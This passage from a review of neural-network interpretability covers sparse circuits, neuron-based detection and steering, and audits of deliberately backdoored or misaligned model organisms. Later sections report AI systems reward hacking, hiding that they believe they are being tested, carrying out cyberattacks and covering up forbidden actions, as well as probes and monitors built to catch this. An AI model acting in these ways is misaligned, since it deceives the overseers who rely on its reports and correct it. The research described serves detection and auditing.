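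The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and nine edges, few enough to describe completely. The first MLP computes two signals. One is active on any opening quotation mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark. This account includes why attention goes to the right token, an explanation that most neuron and CLT graphs omit.

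Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, so Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and cause mistakes. They predicted that an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment would cause mistakes too. Both predictions held in the complete model, not just in the pruned circuit. This is better evidence than a low loss on the original task because the researchers used the circuit to predict errors that they hadn't used to find it.

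### What sparse weights cost

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both in training and in use. This is partly due to hardware. An H100 GPU can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on dense matrices, but only about 60 trillion on the general-purpose cores that scattered weights require. Gao and colleagues say sparse models are unlikely ever to match frontier models.

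Making a model sparser while keeping its total size fixed makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights can have both smaller circuits and better predictions. However, the models in the main scaling experiment had at most 14.8 million nonzero weights, and Llama 3.1 8B has over 500 times as many. The November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* still describes keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights as a challenge.

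Sparse training also doesn't give every node a single meaning. Gao and colleagues found that concepts were often still spread across several nodes in circuits for harder tasks, and that only some nodes from the string circuit kept the same meaning across all the training data.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether single weights can be interpreted. They set a weight to zero, found where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. They then restored the weight only where the rule applied, and separately only where it didn't. A rule counted as good if the first restoration undid at least 75% of the damage and the second undid at most 25%.

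In two sparse models, 15% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights had a rule that reliably passed tests on new text, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. Sparse training helps, but most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still had no short description that worked.

Gao and colleagues propose using bridges to study models that already exist. Bridges are small networks that translate activations between a dense model and a sparse model trained alongside it, before each attention and MLP block. A researcher can find a meaningful node in the sparse model, change it and transfer the change to the dense model. In a four-layer dense model, changing the node for quotation mark type made the model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. An edit for another task had a weaker effect.

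This could make sparse training useful for studying larger models, but two successful edits don't show that both models use the same circuit. Gao and colleagues note that each bridge amounts to an SAE whose features are the sparse model's activations. The approach therefore brings back the reconstruction problem that training a sparse model from scratch avoids.

### Readable circuits that may be wrong

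A replication from February 2026 confirmed much of the original result but raised doubts about what the circuits mean. Sparse models trained on simple stories had smaller circuits than a dense model on two pronoun tasks, but only some of them did on a third task, predicting whether a sentence ends with a question mark. The circuits looked readable, but four observations suggested that they didn't always match what the full model was doing.

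In the replication, pruning also found a circuit for a nonsense task, which was to continue a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. A circuit of about 30 nodes did this with over 95% accuracy, while the real task of choosing "he" or "she" took about ten nodes. It is somewhat reassuring that the nonsense task needed more nodes, but the model had no reason to learn that task.

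Pruning could also remove an important part of the mechanism. In the complete model, one attention head focused on the name when the model predicted a pronoun. After pruning, the same head attended equally to every word, and the circuit worked only because the remaining nodes were almost inactive except on names.

Some nodes represented different things in the pruned circuit and the complete model. One node distinguished questions from statements in the pruned circuit, but its activation at the end of the sentence didn't in the complete model. An analyst who looked only at the pruned circuit would have given the node a convincing but false label.

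The fourth observation is that circuits can fail on sentences unlike those used for pruning. In one task, the model had to choose a pronoun for the first of two people. The two always had different genders in the pruning examples, so a circuit could succeed by looking only at the second person and choosing the opposite pronoun. The complete model was right 81% of the time when both people had the same gender, so it couldn't have relied on this trick. But when the replication repeated the pruning from 100 random starting points, many of the resulting circuits failed on almost all of these same-gender sentences.

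Normalisation explains part of the problem. Suppose ten nodes each add 0.1 towards the right answer in a vector of length 10. After division by the length, their total contribution is 0.1. If pruning leaves one of these nodes but shrinks the vector to length 1, that node alone also contributes 0.1. Holding the normalisation factors at their original values made the circuits much larger. It improved the circuits' behaviour on same-gender sentences in one model but worsened it in another.

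The criticism applies to the pruning method more than to sparse training. The replication also set removed nodes to zero rather than to the averages Gao and colleagues had used, because zeroing gave smaller circuits. The circuits Gao and colleagues found may therefore be more faithful. They acknowledge that using averages is an imperfect test too, and they found that a stricter test, which replaces each removed node with values it takes on other real texts, was much harder to pass.

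Neuron circuits face a similar risk, since a search over enough combinations can find units whose removal happens to produce the right answer. The risk is lower for RelP because it ranks neurons by their estimated effects and doesn't adjust the selection to pass the final test. Methods that learn a ranking by repeatedly ablating the model can more easily end up selecting such units. Gao and colleagues found that learned pruning gave far smaller circuits than ranking by attribution, but some of that difference could come from selecting units that pass the test by coincidence.

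### The approaches side by side

| Approach | Extra training | Reconstruction error | Example of circuit size | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP neurons | None | None | About 200 nodes for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B | Disputed: one main job for about 90% of poles in one audit, two to five concepts per neuron in another study |
| SAE features | One SAE for each layer and location | Yes, varies between SAEs | Similar to neurons when both describe MLPs | Often a clear theme, but random networks can score as well |
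| Transcoder features (CLT) | About 210 GPU-hours for a 2B model, 3,844 for a 9B model | 11.5% and 21.7% in the largest CLTs | 55 nodes for one acronym, after pruning | Better description scores than strongly active neurons, but often too specific |
| Weight-sparse models | 100 to 1,000 times the compute of a similar dense model | None in the sparse model, some with bridges | 12 nodes and nine edges for closing a string | People can trace simple tasks by hand, but only 10% to 15% of weights have a reliable description |

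The circuit sizes don't show which approach needs the fewest components. The agreement circuit covers the MLPs' role across many sentences, the acronym graph covers one prompt and leaves out much of the influence, and the string circuit comes from a tiny model on a task with only two possible answers.

For an existing model, the most useful test would compare a CLT with neurons ranked by RelP, using the same prompts and number of nodes. Researchers could show each graph to people who hadn't seen the model's answers and ask them to predict the effect of changing a node or rewriting the prompt. A CLT would be worth training if its graphs led to better predictions, especially on unusual prompts, where its reconstruction is weakest.

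## Neurons as tools for detecting, steering and auditing

A neuron can be useful in safety work even if researchers don't know the circuit it belongs to. A developer can use a neuron that fires reliably on harmful text to detect such text, or strengthen one that pushes the model towards refusing a request. In the second part of their November 2026 study, Shone and Dunlap tested such uses in open-weight models. They first compared neurons with trained tools for detection and steering, then used neurons to audit models whose behaviour had been changed by further training.

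### Choosing neurons without labelled examples

Neurons need no extra training or labels, so the main task is finding the right ones among hundreds of thousands. Shone and Dunlap used either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons, based on the passages that activate them most strongly, automated descriptions, and the words that the J-lens associates with their output vectors. Descriptions already exist for some models. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) released one for every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A finetuned model with 8 billion parameters wrote these descriptions, which scored similarly to a human expert's on automated metrics.

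What makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the output matter for different jobs, as three invented neurons for threatening messages show:

| Fires on | Promotes | As a detector | For steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threatening messages | "police", "report" | Good | Produces warnings, not threats |
| Any heated conversation | "hurt", "revenge" | Too many false alarms | Affects how threatening the text is |
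| Threatening messages | "hurt", "revenge" | Good | Affects how threatening the text is |

Someone who chose neurons only by descriptions of what activates them would pick the first and third, but the first would steer the model less well than they expected.

### Detecting harmful text

The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

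Neurons beat the simpler searches, probably because a neuron in the middle of a model receives a vector that already contains a lot of context. A keyword filter flags "How do I kill a Python process?" and misses a threat that avoids every word on its list. A similarity search may confuse a news report about fraud with an attempt at fraud, because they share a subject.

The gap between neurons and trained classifiers has a simple explanation if both use the same activations. A detector made from one neuron and a linear classifier compute

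`neuron score = s × h_i`

`classifier score = c_1 h_1 + c_2 h_2 + c_3 h_3 + … + b`

where `s` is 1 or −1, depending on which pole responds to the harm, and training sets the coefficients `c` and the offset `b`. The single neuron is the special case in which all coefficients but one are zero. With enough labelled examples that resemble the texts it will meet later, the classifier should therefore do at least as well. Neurons have a better chance when labels are scarce, for example when a new kind of misuse has just appeared. A developer could also use neurons to find the first few hundred examples, have people check them, and train a classifier on the result.

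Earlier work used many more neurons at once. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) describes a detector that uses the activations of "safety neurons" to predict, before the model writes anything, whether its reply will contain harmful content. According to the 2025 conference abstract, about 5% of neurons are safety neurons. That would be around 23,000 neurons in a model the size of Llama 3.1 8B, so this kind of detector gives an early warning but no short explanation for it.

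### Steering with an output vector

To steer a model, researchers usually add a chosen vector to the residual stream while it runs. A neuron's output vector can serve directly:

`r′ = r + c w_i`

Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron as a context-gated steering vector, because in normal use the model adds `w_i` only when the context opens the neuron's gate. Steering adds `w_i` regardless of context. The sign of `c` has to match the intended pole, so promoting "John" with Llama's neuron 2760 in layer 28 requires a negative `c`.

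They found that neurons steer behaviour about as well as trained methods. That is a good result for vectors that need no training, though the trained methods may not be a strong baseline. In the AxBench comparison, asking for the concept in the prompt worked far better than SAE features or a difference in means.

Steering a single neuron can change what a language model says it is. The *Neuron Persona Library* pushed each of Qwen3-8B's neurons up and then down, one neuron at a time, and each time asked the model "Who are you?" In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or about 4%, the model said it was someone or something other than an AI. For example, it said it was a smallpox virus when neuron 271 in layer 7 was pushed up.

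These pushes are very large. The creators started with a vector 1.25 times as long as a typical residual stream vector in that layer, and reduced it only if the reply was incoherent. If the original vector has length 100 and the push adds 125 at a right angle, the result has length √(100² + 125²), or about 160. Normalisation then rescales the result, which shrinks everything the model had computed so far to about 62% of its usual size. The smallpox reply is therefore weak evidence of what neuron 271 does at its normal strength. The library also tests only one prompt.

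*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) gives a more general reason not to infer a vector's meaning from its steering effect. Hewitt trained one vector that steers a model towards a different task at each of four strengths. He also trained two vectors that each steer well for one task but, when added together, steer for an unrelated third. He optimised these vectors to have these effects, and a neuron's output vector may well be more consistent. But testing a neuron at one strength can't establish that, and neither can testing neurons one at a time if a developer plans to use several together.

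Side effects are the other risk. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* found that the neurons most important for safety overlap heavily with those most important for helpfulness. Activating the shared neurons in the way that helpfulness training does made the models less safe, and the reverse also held. Harabor, Ye and colleagues (2026) warn in *Ghost Hunt* that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers.

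### Comparing a finetuned model with its base

Neurons have a clearer advantage for studying how finetuning changes a model. Finetuning starts from the base model's weights, so each neuron in the finetuned model has a counterpart in the base model with the same layer and number. Learned features have no such built-in match, so researchers who use them to compare two models must train one set that covers both or work out which features correspond.

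Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron with its base version in three kinds of model organism, the field's term for a model that researchers have deliberately given a known flaw:

- A model with a **backdoor** behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in its input.
- **Emergent misalignment** is broad misbehaviour that follows from finetuning on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code.
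- In **subliminal learning**, a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even though those outputs seem to have nothing to do with it.

Researchers looked for the neurons behind a model's trained behaviour and built auditing methods that find that behaviour from the weights. Neurons helped an auditor uncover the hidden behaviours. The researchers also concluded that finetuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining. If that holds more widely, an auditor can use descriptions of the base model's neurons to interpret the finetuned model.

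A small example shows why the weights can reveal what ordinary text does not. Suppose the residual stream has two coordinates, one for cooking and one for a trigger word, and finetuning changes both the gate and the up vector of a neuron from (1, 0) to (1, 4):

| Text | Residual stream | Activation in the base model | Activation after finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A recipe | (2, 0) | 3.5 | 3.5 |
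| The trigger word | (0, 1) | 0 | 15.7 |

An auditor who ran both versions on a million recipes would see no difference in behavior, but would find the change immediately by comparing the weights. If the neuron's output vector promotes insults, for example, the auditor could also reasonably guess that the trigger makes the model produce insults.

The method works less well if finetuning changes an earlier layer instead. That layer could learn to turn the trigger word into the vector for cooking, and this neuron would then fire on the trigger even though its own weights hadn't changed. The auditor would have to find the altered neurons or attention heads in the earlier layer.

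Model organisms are also easier to audit than many models in circulation. Harabor and colleagues point out that over 9,000 models on Hugging Face have "abliterated" in their name, meaning that someone has removed their tendency to refuse requests. Each differs from its original, so a backdoor added at the same time would be mixed in with the expected changes. The researchers' attempt to switch off backdoors in 16 models by steering mostly failed. A direction built from six general questions worked no better than random directions. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user who already knew the trigger would have little need for the method. Comparing neurons doesn't require knowing the trigger, but it requires the original model and some way to tell suspicious changes from expected ones.

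### Unlearning that hides knowledge

Shone and Dunlap applied the same comparison to unlearning, which is further training meant to make a model forget something dangerous. They studied publicly released models that various methods had trained to forget the material in WMDP-cyber, the cybersecurity part of a benchmark for hazardous knowledge. Most of these methods appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and the neurons help show how they hide it.

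A benchmark score can't distinguish the two outcomes, because accuracy falls whether the facts are gone or the model merely fails to produce them. The difference matters most for open-weight models, since a developer can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. The result covers one subject and a particular set of methods, so it doesn't show that real removal is impossible. But a developer who relies on unlearning to make a release safe needs evidence from inside the model as well as a low score.

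The finding also fits the first part of the study, where Shone and Dunlap reported that facts are spread over many neurons. A method that deleted a fact would have to alter many small contributions without damaging related knowledge. Suppressing the answer is an easier way to lower the score, and most training objectives reward deletion and suppression equally.

### The dataset objection

Nine days before these results appeared, testingthewaters published an objection to Goodfire's two posts. The objection applies to any method that describes neurons from samples of text, and it starts from the field's original purpose. In its 2021 framework for transformer circuits, Anthropic justified reverse engineering by noting that people keep discovering behaviours, some harmful, in models they trained years earlier. A description of a neuron can explain such behaviours only if it holds on text unlike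 the samples used to write it.

testingthewaters therefore asks what Goodfire's dataset contains and lists five kinds of text worth testing:

- patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt, such as observations from a randomly generated decision problem whose next observation it must predict
- gibberish
- "glitch" tokens and other sequences known to make models behave strangely
- system prompts, constitutions and other documents that developers give special weight in training
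- jailbreaks and malicious prompts

The post also proposes judging an explanation's worth by whether it helps you predict what the model will do better than reading the prompt would.

The objection is argued without experiments, but the mechanism it describes is plausible. Tigges and colleagues searched a corpus of 10 billion tokens for their neurons' strongest activations. If a trigger phrase never occurs in that corpus, it can't influence descriptions based on those activations, however strongly it activates the neuron. In the cooking example, the description would be "recipes", and tests on additional ordinary text would confirm it.

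Learned features are at least as vulnerable as neurons to unfamiliar text. The units of an SAE or a transcoder depend on a sample of text, as do their descriptions, while for neurons only the descriptions do. When Ameisen and colleagues traced a jailbreak written in scrambled spelling, most of what they found on the scrambled words was reconstruction error. A neuron would still have an exact activation and a fixed output vector on those words, even if its description were wrong.

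The audits of finetuned models answer part of the objection. Backdoors are rare behaviours by design, and in these audits neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. The methods that work from the weights find them without a dataset that contains the behaviour. These methods also pass the test of being more informative than the prompt, since an auditor can use them before anyone has found a prompt that triggers the behaviour. If finetuning mostly reuses existing functions, a description based on ordinary text can correctly describe a neuron's effect even if it is wrong about when the neuron fires.

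But these audits require a clean version of the model for comparison. If a dangerous tendency comes from pretraining, the base model has it too, and the comparison won't reveal it. Developers of frontier models can compare successive checkpoints, though a long training run makes far more changes than planting a backdoor does, both good and bad. The detection experiments cover harmful text, which is close to the last item on the list above. They don't show that neuron descriptions remain accurate on gibberish, glitch tokens or patterns the model has just learned from its prompt. An easy next step would be to take neurons with well-tested descriptions, run the model on all five kinds of text, and count how often the strong activations match the descriptions.

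### What a monitor needs

The laboratories that did most to develop learned features have changed what they want from interpretability. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's team used to focus mainly on fully understanding networks by decomposing them into interpretable components. Over the past year it has moved substantially towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on monitoring misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise. Google DeepMind's team made a similar move a year earlier, which Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* as a pivot from ambitious reverse engineering to solving problems directly and measuring progress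 empirically.

One of Lindsey's reasons is that a model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what it is doing. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that AI systems, including Claude, have already misbehaved in serious ways, such as cyberattacks on real people and systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

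The choice between neurons and features matters less for a monitor than for a circuit. A monitor has to detect the behaviour, raise few false alarms and run on every token with little compute. It doesn't have to divide the whole computation into meaningful parts, and a probe on the residual stream, which uses neither neurons nor features, is often enough.

Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) is about models that satisfy a task's scoring without doing what its designers wanted. Across three open models and three benchmarks, the company found this in 50% to 96% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark. The researchers used simple synthetic code examples to find a direction in the models' activations that accompanies the behaviour, then trained probes to detect it. Goodfire reports that the probes catch cases that language models miss when they read the written reasoning,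 and that the probes generalise well beyond their training data. Three of the five people who wrote Goodfire's paper on neurons also worked on this one, so even advocates of neurons use a trained direction for detection.

Using neurons doesn't save much compute at runtime either. In Llama 3.1 8B, a linear probe on the residual stream takes 4,096 multiplications per token, and so does a single ReLU SAE feature. Reading a neuron's activation avoids these because the model computes it anyway, but they add little to the billions of multiplications the model already does per token. Neurons mainly reduce the need for training and labels.

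Some tools for finding causes use neither neurons nor features. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains one copy of a language model to describe a residual stream vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, this method revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't mention it. Agents with the tool also beat the baselines on a benchmark where they investigate a deliberately misaligned model. The descriptions are easier to use than a list of neurons, but training doesn't directly reward them for being true, so the researchers checked their case studies with other methods.

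Neurons could provide one such check, because the residual stream is a sum. If a linear probe takes the residual stream without normalisation and has direction `p`, neuron *i* directly contributes

`h_i × (w_i · p)`

to the score at its own token position. These contributions, together with those of the attention blocks and the original word vector, add up exactly to the score before any constant offset. An SAE allows a similar calculation, but leaves a remainder for its reconstruction error.

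Suppose a probe for reward hacking gives a score of 6, of which 2.5 comes from a neuron that fires on attempts to find hidden test files and 1.2 from a neuron that fires on exam questions. The first neuron's contribution is a good reason to raise an alarm. If neurons like the second supplied most of the score, the probe might be responding to tests in general, and it would then also flag a model that was helping a student revise.
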